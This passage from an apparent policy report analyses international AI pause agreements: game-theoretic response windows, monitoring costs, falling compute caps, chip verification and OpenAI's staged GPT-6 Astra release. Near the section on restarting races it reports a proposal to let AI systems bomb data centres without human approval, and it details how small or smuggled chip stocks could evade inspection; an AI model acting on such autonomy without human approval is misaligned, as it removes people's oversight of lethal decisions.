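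The incident channel carries only what a government chooses to report, so it is not an inspection system. It could still help keep false alarms from ending an agreement, if the two countries ever make one. Exchanging testing methods might matter more. In RAND's model, mutual caution is easier to sustain when both governments believe the danger of racing is large compared with the advantage of being first. Joint work on tests could bring their estimates closer together. It could also convince both that the danger is small, and then neither would have much reason to accept either kind of limit.

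## How long a rival has to answer a secret breach

Detecting a secret training run helps only if the other side still has time to act. The response window is the time others have to answer a secret breach before it succeeds. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 preprint, the economist Li Gan models a pause between two countries and finds that this window shrinks every month, even if both comply. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a country that cheats later needs less time to succeed.

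The model covers the period from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months. One country leads by six months, and its rival would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. These inputs are based on rough judgements by the AI Futures Project, which puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and the catch-up time at about a year.

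### Why a halted leader stays ahead longer than its lead

The catch-up time is twice the lead because the follower has two sources of progress. It does its own research, and it picks up what the leader has discovered, for instance by copying the leader's methods or training on the outputs of its models. Gan calls this second source diffusion and assumes that it closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so the follower gains less from it as the gap narrows.

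Suppose, with invented numbers, that the follower is 30 units behind. Its own research adds 1 unit a month, and diffusion closes 13.3% of the remaining gap, which is 4 units a month at first. If the leader also moves at 5 units a month, the follower stays six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower slows to 3 units a month by the time the gap is 15 and to 1.4 by the time it is 3. The formula for the catch-up time is

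ln(1 + u)/δ,

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month (here δ is not the discount factor) and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. With u = 4 and δ = 0.133, the result is about 12 months.

In Gan's full calibration, where research also speeds up over time, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. This share follows from the assumed lead and catch-up time, and nobody has measured it. In the simpler version with constant research speed, it would be 94% for a lead of four months and 58% for a lead of eight. The catch-up time is also uncertain. Scher and colleagues estimate it at six months, which would halve the window before the pause began.

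A leader that slows down without stopping also has less time to react. In the invented example, the follower never overtakes a leader moving at 3 units a month, because its own research adds only 1 unit a month. But the gap shrinks towards 15 units, and the follower would need only about 8 months to close it after a halt, down from 12. A country that phased in limits on its own could therefore keep its lead but lose a third of its time to react.

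If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same. In the simulations, a 12-month mutual pause with continued safety research lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 27%, and a 36-month pause lowers it to 2.3%. These figures assume that the first country to finish the 18-month stretch also ends the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is 79% instead of 7%.

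### Two conditions for a voluntary pause

At a review date, each country chooses whether to keep pausing or to resume development in secret. Gan gives each country these payoffs:

| Outcome for one country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It resumes in secret and the rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the rival advances | 0.6 |

The payoffs assume that each country values survival at 1 and full control over advanced AI at another 4, and expects half of that control unless one side breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both advance. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values for survival and control.

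Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. The two countries can hire inspectors who would discover a breach at an average rate of m findings a month. If the response window lasts w months, the chance that they discover it in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A country that gets caught faces a race worth 1.0, and one that escapes gets 3.2. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5,

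which requires mw to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. This number measures the temptation to break out. Monitoring must be at least the temptation divided by the window, so a window half as long requires twice as much monitoring.

The other condition is that monitoring must not lower a country's payoff by more than the 1.5 it gains from a mutual pause compared with a race. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, so m can be at most 1.5/27, about 0.056, or one finding every 18 months on average. The two conditions meet at a critical window length of 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the loss from enough monitoring to deter a breach would outweigh the gain from the pause.

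On the first day the window is 12 months, and the monthly detection rate, m, must be about 0.032. At that rate inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme, and would find it within the window only 32% of the time. This is enough to deter cheating because, compared with complying, a cheat loses 1.5 if caught in time and gains only 0.7 otherwise.

But if a government cheats anyway, perhaps because it values control more than Gan assumes, it succeeds 68% of the time. To cut that chance to 10%, the inspectors would need a rate of 0.192. Maintaining that rate would lower each country's payoff by 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause. So the voluntary agreement in this example protects poorly against any government that doesn't reason as the model assumes, though it deters those that do.

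The model's omissions make the conditions look easier to meet than they may be. It assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that monitoring costs only money, leaving out the loss of military secrets that Coe and Vaynman stress. Enough monitoring also doesn't guarantee a pause, because racing by both sides remains an equilibrium in this model too.

### Why the window shrinks

Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months, whether or not the countries are using it to develop new models. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts to cheat in month 12 has the same gap to close as one that starts on the first day, but its research runs twice as fast.

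| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Monitoring needed, in findings per month | Payoff from pausing after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The time a rival has to answer a secret breach falls to the critical 6.89 months in month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter a breach in month 24, but the monitoring would leave each country with a payoff of 0.70, less than the 1.0 it could get by racing, so both would refuse to pay for it.

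The shrinking window also affects how a treaty should define timely detection. A rule requiring inspectors to discover any breach within a year might be adequate on the first day. But if the follower starts cheating at month 12 and inspectors discover it ten months later, they will have met the deadline more than a month after the follower overtook the leader. Gan suggests either tightening the detection standard over time or setting an earlier date for resuming development.

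The next table shows how the last date on which the countries would still cooperate changes with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
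| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

Doubling the cost of monitoring raises the critical window to 13.8 months, longer than the 12 available on the first day. Halving the cost lowers the window to 3.45 months, and the example then stops at month 31.8 for another reason: too little of Gan's 36-month pause remains for the follower to catch up before the leader resumes on schedule.

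The follower normally does less safety research than the leader. In the simulation, matching the leader's level cuts the risk during a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the game's assumed 10% risk raises the payoff from pausing from 2.5 to 2.6. A country that cheats loses this benefit, so countries are less tempted to cheat, and the critical window shrinks to 5.44 months. Inspectors would have to check the safety programme as well as the pause, but the later date still holds as long as this raises monitoring costs by less than 27%.

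The speed of AI progress has little effect on how long a rival has to respond. If the full-speed stretch takes 36 months instead of 18, and the follower's lag and catch-up time stay the same, the last date to respond moves only from month 18.9 to 19.1.

### Rivals that are closer together

A follower that depends on diffusion slows down as it approaches the leader, which gives the leader extra time, but a follower with more compute of its own slows down less. In the next table, monitoring costs and payoffs are the same as before, and the similarity between the two countries varies.

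| The two countries | Window on the first day, in months | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Six months apart, 81% of the follower's initial progress from diffusion | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Six months apart, 41% from diffusion | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Six months apart, equal compute, no diffusion | 4.4 | Never begins |
| Equal in both, six-month lead decisive | 6.0 | Never begins |
| Equal in both, 12-month lead decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
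| Equal in both, 18-month lead decisive | 18.0 | 22.8 |

A follower with the leader's compute needs only 4.4 months to close a six-month gap, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. An agreement could still begin if monitoring cost half as much, since the critical window would then be 3.45 months.

When the countries are equally capable, either one moves ahead as soon as it cheats. Gan therefore measures the time a rival has to respond by how long a breakout takes to produce a decisive lead. A 12-month lead is the progress that full-speed development would make in the first 12 months of the 18-month stretch.

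The main example also depends on what counts as decisive. The follower succeeds once it overtakes the leader's frozen position, which assumes that even a temporary lead is decisive. But in Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day while the leader waits the full 36 months still loses the race, because the leader resumes on schedule and reaches the end of the stretch first, in month 39.6. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating.

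The leader could also cheat, and the main example gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond, although the leader's compute grows as well. If that time also shrinks, and a 12-month lead is decisive, cooperation ends in month 12.4 instead of 18.9. Cooperation also ends sooner if the stakes favour the leader. If the leader expected 55% of the control after a race rather than half, the follower would gain less from pausing, and cooperation would end in month 10.8.

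Some plans for a pause would make the rivals more alike. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticises the AI Futures Project's ten-year plan partly for this reason. Under that plan, the United States' share of the world's compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. By then, all research on algorithms is also public. Such terms may help persuade the weaker country to sign, but in Gan's model they would also reduce the time either country has to answer a breach.

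### What a limit on compute growth would buy

Gan models a pause at a fixed level of capability and does not consider limits that tighten in steps, so this report infers the consequences for such schedules from the model's equations. Most directly, the window shrinks because installed compute grows, so limiting that growth should keep the window open for longer.

Two equal countries make the simplest case. Let γ be the monthly growth rate of research speed and let a lead of D months be decisive. The response window in month d of the pause is

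(1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γD) − 1)e^(−γd)].

Setting this equal to the critical 6.89 months and solving for d gives the last date on which cooperation holds:

d = (1/γ) × ln[(e^(γD) − 1)/(e^(6.89γ) − 1)].

When compute doubles every six months, research speed doubles every 12. With D = 12, the date is

12 × log₂[(2^(12/12) − 1)/(2^(6.89/12) − 1)] = 12 × log₂(1/0.489) ≈ 12.4 months.

If compute grows at half that rate, research speed doubles every 24 months, and the date becomes

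24 × log₂[(2^(12/24) − 1)/(2^(6.89/24) − 1)] = 24 × log₂(0.414/0.220) ≈ 21.9 months.

Halving the growth rate thus adds about nine and a half months. This calculation keeps the window on the first day at 12 months, which understates the benefit if a decisive lead requires a fixed amount of progress, because that progress would take longer with a slower-growing stock of chips. The window on the first day would then be about 14 months, and cooperation would last until month 28.4.

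| Compute doubles every | Last month of cooperation, if the window opens at 12 months | Last month, if a decisive lead takes a fixed amount of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| 12 months | 21.9 | 28.4 |
| 36 months | 60 | 92 |
| Never | No end from this cause | No end from this cause |

The lower rates resemble those in Plan A. According to a passage quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, the plan caps the growth of robot and compute production at fourfold a year in the early 2030s, which means doubling every six months. According to Forethought, the total stock of compute then grows by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034 to 2040, or doubles every 36 to 12 months. At the slow end, cooperation would last about 60 months, the length of Plan A's pause.

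But Plan A's pause would begin with far more compute than Gan's, so its first window could be much shorter than 12 months. Forethought calculates that the stock of compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes AI improve itself about five times as fast. At that rate, progress that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033. Gan's square-root rule gives a smaller speed-up, about 3.2 times for ten times the compute. If the window is 12 months on the first day, using the AI Futures Project's estimate in the equation for equal countries moves the end of cooperation from month 12.4 to month 9.7.

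Compute growth might also slow without any treaty. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that uncertain returns and longer construction times will hold back investment. A government that counted on this slowdown would be relying on a forecast, but with a limit on chip production, it could inspect for compliance.

Forethought prefers to stop hardware growth altogether and let capabilities advance slowly through better software, partly because governments can lift such a limit later, while a country that has built too many data centres will be reluctant to destroy them. It acknowledges two serious drawbacks: software discoveries leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and adding compute may be a safer way to make AI more capable than changing how it works. A freeze on chips also wouldn't stop a cheat from adopting, all at once, the forbidden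 methods that researchers discover during a pause.

Reducing the stock of chips would give a rival even more time to respond. In Gan's model, removing half of each country's chips undoes six months of growth, so cooperation between the equal countries would last until month 18.4 instead of 12.4. This works only if the chips are removed rather than left idle. Idle chips keep retaliation possible, but they also leave less time for it, because a country that cheats can switch its own back on.

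The equations assume that a secret programme can use all of a country's research compute, but it may have less. If inspectors could verify most chips, the programme would have to use the rest. With a quarter of the usual research compute, it would run at half speed at first and need about 19 months to gain a 12-month lead. With 1%, it would need about three and a half years. How much compute a country could hide is uncertain. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that inspectors could not completely rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the largest would be difficult to conceal.

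### Steps and prohibition against the same clock

A stepwise cap on training runs does not slow the growth of installed compute. In the schedule from the first section, the cap falls to its final level on 1 January 2030, two years after the first step. Under Gan's assumptions, counted from that first step, the window for answering a secret breach would have shrunk to 5.74 months by then, and cooperation would have been no longer worthwhile since late July 2029. An immediate prohibition would face the same July deadline but would already have been in full force for almost 19 months.

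That comparison is rough because developers continue to advance during the early steps of the schedule, a case Gan's payoffs do not cover. A cheater would have to advance faster than rivals that are also advancing, and the leader's advantage might grow or shrink. The stepwise limit also gives governments time to train inspectors, which could lower the cost of monitoring. Halving that cost would extend the deadline in the main example well past the final step.

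If the two governments freeze installed compute when the schedule begins, neither can breach faster by waiting for the last step. The order of the limits then matters more than the number of steps. A schedule that limits chips first and tightens the training cap later leaves a rival more time to respond than one that limits training first and chips last.

Governments that expected the pause to collapse in month 19 might spend the months before it preparing to race. In Gan's model, backward induction does not unravel the pause, because the chance of getting caught in time deters a breach at each review date, whatever happens at later ones. But Gan solves each review date separately and does not model repeated renewal.

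Negotiators could instead tie the steps to this window. The LessWrong post *AI breakout time* proposes an adaptive threshold that aims to keep at least two to three years between permitted AI and gravely dangerous capabilities. It expresses doubt that anyone can estimate this time accurately, and calls for the true figure to be at least a year even if the estimate is wrong. Governments could reach the target by allowing fewer chips or weaker models. If someone published a powerful model that exceeded the limit, governments would lower the number of chips any one owner could hold.

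Such a limit needs no fixed dates, but its first step would be severe. The author thinks reaching the target would probably require destroying the most capable OpenAI and Anthropic models of September 2026.

### Whether the other side would restart

Detection deters a breach only if the other country would respond by resuming development. In Gan's main example it would, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and continuing to wait is worth 0.6. The control it regains by racing outweighs the added cost and risk.

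The result changes if governments believe the scenario's estimates of danger, which put the risk of catastrophe at 80% when countries race from the first day. With the other values unchanged, restarting would be worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2, while waiting would be worth at least 0. The injured country would rather let its rival win than join a race that is likely to kill everyone, so no amount of monitoring could deter a breach.

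Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous. The threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months, and at the baseline monitoring cost, cooperation is possible from then until month 10.4. A government that wanted a pause to begin at once would therefore need another deterrent, such as sanctions, for the first half-year. It could also try to do the safety research before the full stop, during the early steps of a schedule. But capabilities would be rising in those months, so the race might not become any safer.

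A lower estimate of the danger creates the opposite problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes a lower case in which full-speed development carries a 25% risk and racing from the first day carries 28%. The threat to restart the race is then credible immediately, but a pause is worth so little that cooperation lasts only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. The 18.9 months in the main example depend on governments fearing AI enough to pay for inspection, but not so much that they would refuse to race again.

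Plan A uses a harsher threat because a restart might be too slow once so much compute has accumulated. Each country would place its data centres where the other could destroy them after a breach. Forethought doubts that the victim would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would lose its own in return. Only the chips each country had kept in storage would survive, and China's stock would fall from about half the size of the American one to about a tenth. China would have a worse chance of winning the race that followed, and its economy would suffer immediately.

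This threat would work only if both governments remained convinced that a fast race was worse than losing most of their data centres. A new president might disagree, and a few days of hesitation could be enough for the cheat to succeed. Forethought suggests that as compute accumulates, governments could hand the decision to highly reliable AI systems, which would bomb data centres without human approval if they detected a violation. That would be hard to reconcile with Trump and Xi's November 2026 understanding on keeping people involved in military decisions.

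## Whether a compute cap can be checked and keeps its force

Governments must notice a breach before they can respond to it, whether by racing again or by attacking data centres. The cap must also still rule out the AI systems they fear. Inspectors can already check parts of a compute cap, but the cap rules out fewer of those systems as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute.

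### Why count chips

Researchers can share a better training method in conversation, and a finished model is just a file. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the top openly available models at around one terabyte, small enough to fit on a portable drive. It also describes proving that a developer has deleted every copy of a model as an unsolved problem. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it.

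Those chips come from very few suppliers. TSMC makes almost all the advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart (2024) count fewer than 20 factories that make the leading chips in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They would therefore track chips from the factory onwards and search for secret data centres only as a supplement.

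Governments could also restrict research. MIRI describes over 20 ways to check such restrictions, including international search warrants and automated reviews of training code, and says whistleblower protection would be easy to introduce. Barnett adds that few people can currently advance the frontier, so others might notice if a secret programme recruited them. This check would no longer work if AI systems could do the research themselves.

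### What inspectors could use today

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must confirm that known chips did only what their owner reports and that the owner has no unreported chips. The paper describes six largely independent ways to do this for projects that use thousands of chips for months. The table combines its assessment with that of Scher and Thiergart, who also consider simple inspections.

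| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry, site inspections, cameras | Where declared chips are, and that they stay there | Usable now if governments grant access |
| Whistleblowers, staff interviews, national intelligence | Secret sites and false reports | Usable with little preparation, effect uncertain |
| Security features inside chips | Each chip's location and past work | At least two years away |
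| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | Whether the chips ran only declared work | Needs development |
| Power meters and other sensors, with reruns of declared work | Whether declared work accounts for all the chip time | Needs development and a computing site both sides trust |

Researchers have since built or designed several of the missing tools. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a data centre, so that auditors can later check the owner's account against it. The design does not address undeclared chips. MIRI also reports a program that recognises training from a chip's memory use and power draw, and a way to rerun a model so that its outputs match exactly, which leaves no small discrepancies where a cheat could hide other work.

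Barnett warns that monitoring tools still have to advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* contains a guess that stopgap measures might take about a year to put in place, and that sturdier features inside chips might be ready a year later.

Compute accounting lets inspectors rule out a forbidden run without identifying every computation. A data centre shows that its verified work leaves too little chip time for such a run. On the MIRI draft's figures, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 12,000 chip-days, where one chip-day is one H100 working for a day. That is about 4% of the 300,000 chip-days that a site with 10,000 H100s has in a 30-day month.

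| Cap in FLOP | Chip-days needed to reach it | Share of the month's chip time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 1,200,000 | None, because the site is too small |
| 10²⁵ | 120,000 | 60% |
| 10²⁴ | 12,000 | 96% |
| 10²³ | 1,200 | 99.6% |
| 10²² | 120 | 99.96% |

Someone could cheat by accumulating unverified time over many months, so the real standard would have to be stricter. Even so, the hypothetical stepwise schedule would require inspectors to verify little at this site in its first year, while the prohibition would require them to verify at least 96% from the first day. The MIRI draft would require owners to switch off the chips that account for any shortfall.

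### How better methods loosen a cap

If training methods improve threefold in a year, a developer needs only a third as much compute to produce an equally capable model. To hold capability constant, a cap that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP must fall to 10²⁴/gᵗ after t years, where g is the factor by which training efficiency improves each year.

| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | After three years |
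|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²¹ |
| 10-fold | 10²³ | 10²² | 10²¹ |

If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a cap lowered to match ends up below 10²² FLOP after three years. The MIRI draft starts monitoring at that level. If governments instead left the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, developers could by then lawfully train a model that would take about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. They could match DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, within nine months, or within 15 months if the yearly gain were threefold.

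A compute cap must therefore keep falling to hold capability at a steady ceiling. Even a government that wants to prohibit more capable models immediately needs a schedule of cuts to maintain the prohibition. These cuts are easier to accept than the steps in earlier sections because each one only offsets the capability gained from better methods since the last cut. They would still hurt developers of harmless specialised systems whose methods improve more slowly, unless the rules exempt those systems.

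Governments can postpone cuts to the cap by first setting it well below the level they consider dangerous. Suppose that level is 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. A fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would stay below the dangerous level for about four years if methods became three times as efficient each year, but for only two years if they became ten times as efficient each year. The length of this delay is as uncertain as the dangerous level.

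### How fast methods improve

Published estimates of the yearly gain differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives roughly two- to sixfold, citing a 2024 study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of about three- to fourfold, one of them a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate the gain from better methods and data at about sixfold, with a range from 1 to 50. They combined 38 benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, into one capability scale. To isolate the effect of compute, they compared models of different sizes that developers had trained with the same methods, and they attributed the remaining progress to better methods and data. They had enough data for only three families of models, all versions of Llama. Two of these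 imply a gain of four- or fivefold, and the third implies 20-fold, which they trust less.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The error ranges of the estimates it reviews run from 1.1 to 300. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend.

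MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate, a gain of 16- to 60-fold between 2023 and 2025, though its author expects about 20-fold for the following year. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version objected that the result depends mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could match them with far less compute, which makes progress look faster. The paper estimates what matters for a cap, which is how quickly other developers can match an existing model with less compute, but if the reader is right, the estimate is too high.

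All these estimates come from years when developers were free to scale up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured efficiency gain may depend on this growth. In its experiments, the transformer was about six times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Some of the apparent progress from new inventions may therefore come from a few older ones that become more effective as training runs grow.

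According to Epoch AI, these results imply a yearly gain of only about 2.2-fold at 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 9 × 10²² after three years to keep its force. The estimate extrapolates from experiments about 100,000 times smaller.

A cap might also slow the discovery of better methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and test. An immediate prohibition would stop such experiments, while a stepwise limit starting at 10²⁶ FLOP would let them continue for a while. But *The least understood driver of AI progress* attributes much of the gain to better training data, which a compute cap may hardly affect. Governments that want a cap to last would therefore have to restrict some research too, as the MIRI draft does.

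### The two schedules after correction

The next table shows what the two invented schedules from the first section would really allow. It converts each cap into the compute a developer would need to reach the same capability with January 2028 methods.

| Start of year | Stepwise limit, 3-fold gain | Prohibition, 3-fold gain | Stepwise limit, 10-fold gain | Prohibition, 10-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
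| 2028 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ |
| 2029 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| 2030 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |

If methods become ten times more efficient each year, the stepwise limit never lowers the permitted capability, because its two tenfold cuts only offset the efficiency gains between 2028 and 2030. The prohibition starts out 100 times stricter, but by 2030 both policies allow the same amount of compute. To stay as strict as it was at the start, the prohibition would have to lower its cap to 10²² FLOP by then.

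Somebody has to decide how fast to lower the cap. Suppose a treaty lowers it threefold every year, but training methods become six times as efficient each year. After three years the cap is eight times too high. If the two rates were swapped, the cap would be eight times too low, which would needlessly restrict harmless work but would not let dangerous training through.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel revise the cap regularly. The panel would lower it when a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than any earlier model. The paper also calls for a substantial safety margin because such tests are imprecise. A panel can correct a bad forecast, but its revisions could reopen bargaining unless the treaty makes automatic cuts the default.

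### Who could break a falling cap

More people could also breach a lower cap. The draft treaty exempts clusters of 16 H100s or fewer from registration. The table shows how long a cluster of 16 would need to run to exceed the cap if governments lowered it to keep pace with better methods.

| Time since the start | Time needed, 3-fold gain | Time needed, 6-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 2 years |
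| 1 year | 250 days | 125 days |
| 2 years | 83 days | 21 days |
| 3 years | 28 days | 3.5 days |

Many companies and universities could afford such a cluster, and newer chips would do the work faster.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the compute needed for a breach shrinks, enforcement would first fail at finding hidden chips, because smaller sites are much harder to find. Keeping monitored chips within the rules stays manageable because inspectors can cut a site's power as a last resort, though policing more sites is expensive. Bringing every new chip under monitoring also stays manageable, as long as few factories can make them.

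A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A program that searched satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test data but missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units resemble those of a hospital or hotel. An installation of 100 fits in a 12-metre container and uses about as much electricity as a mid-sized business.

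Sales records can help, but they are more useful for identifying who owns chips than where the chips are. Epoch AI's data, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite, link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but only about 3 million (15%) to a specific site. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

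Stepwise limits and immediate prohibition both face this problem once their caps are low, and the prohibition's cap is low from the start. But a higher cap would make more training of dangerous models lawful without reducing the number of people able to do it. Barnett expects compute-based control to become infeasible if methods keep improving, for instance once a single consumer chip is enough to train a dangerous model. Slowing research or removing hidden chips early would postpone that point under either schedule.

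### Stockpiles, scattered training and copying

Barnett warns that states expecting a ban may stockpile chips beforehand. Some chips are already hard to trace. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of the country's compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The Chinese government could still declare such chips under a treaty, but American inspectors would have few sales records to check the count against.

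If 1% of the median estimate, or 6,600 H100-equivalents, stayed hidden in one place, it could carry out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under two days. A run of 10²⁶ would take about six months. The same stockpile is therefore a greater threat to a prohibition than to a stepwise limit, especially since the owner's rivals have stopped under a prohibition. But a stepwise limit gives states more time to build a stockpile. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. Those chips had twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. Governments that choose a stepwise limit would do well to register new chips from the day they announce the schedule.

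Developers can also spread one training run over several sites, none of which looks large enough to break the rules. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that new methods make this easier. Breaking a lower cap this way takes less hardware, so a prohibition is vulnerable from the first day. A stepwise limit becomes vulnerable later, but researchers have longer to improve distributed training unless the rules restrict that work from the start. MIRI recommends tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and limiting unregistered hardware, all of which governments could begin before either kind of cap takes effect.

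Copying from a stronger model weakens a stepwise limit more. In distillation, developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and took about 3% of the compute. A reduction of that size would loosen a cap about as much as three years of threefold annual gains in efficiency, although results from one small language model may not carry over to today's systems.

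A stepwise limit lets developers train stronger models during its early steps, and they can still copy from those models after the cap drops. Under an immediate prohibition, they could copy only from models that already exist.

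## How limits on deployment and on the use of compute differ from caps

Developers can copy from a stronger model only if they can use it. To slow copying, a government could limit who gets access to a model instead of how much compute goes into training it. A public release is visible to everyone, but hardly anyone outside the company can see what its own staff and software agents do with the model beforehand.

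A release limit is quick to lift because the model already exists and the company only has to open access to it. If a rival cheats, the other side can respond within days, so the parties could adopt the limit in full on the first day, as with other reversible limits.

But a release limit may not slow AI development. Companies use AI models to help build the next ones, so a company can keep a model from its customers and still use it for research. It gives up some revenue, but its next model may arrive on schedule. The threat to lift the limit is also a weak deterrent to cheating, since a rival that cheats to gain a decisive lead will care little about losing customers.

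The leading country might benefit from limiting its own releases. *Agreements Have a Clock* models how long a follower needs to catch up with a leader that has halted. Halving the rate at which the follower picks up the leader's discoveries lengthens that time from 12 months to 14.9. If a release limit had part of that effect while the leader kept developing, the follower would have little reason to see the limit as a concession and match it.

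### Astra's staged release

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in steps. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) rated the model "Critical", a level at which a model can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards.

| Date in 2026 | Who was to get access |
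|---|---|
| From launch | A small group of testers, for the most advanced cybersecurity work |
| 3 September | A limited set of organisations |
| The following days | Most paying ChatGPT users, and developers who build on OpenAI's models |
| From 5 November | More organisations and individual researchers working on cyber defence |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the second and third steps. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that users on the free tier and the cheapest paid plan would not get the model. Riley (2026) reports the November step in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*. On the same day, OpenAI gave selected customers a version of Astra trained for authorised security research.

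These steps loosen the limit over time, whereas the stepwise limits discussed so far tighten. They also depend on OpenAI's own judgement. According to Fortune (2026), the company planned to watch how the testers used Astra and widen access once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration". It had a commercial reason to widen access quickly, because it regards sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that users also objected to the staggered release, and that chief executive Sam Altman apologised and promised broader access soon.

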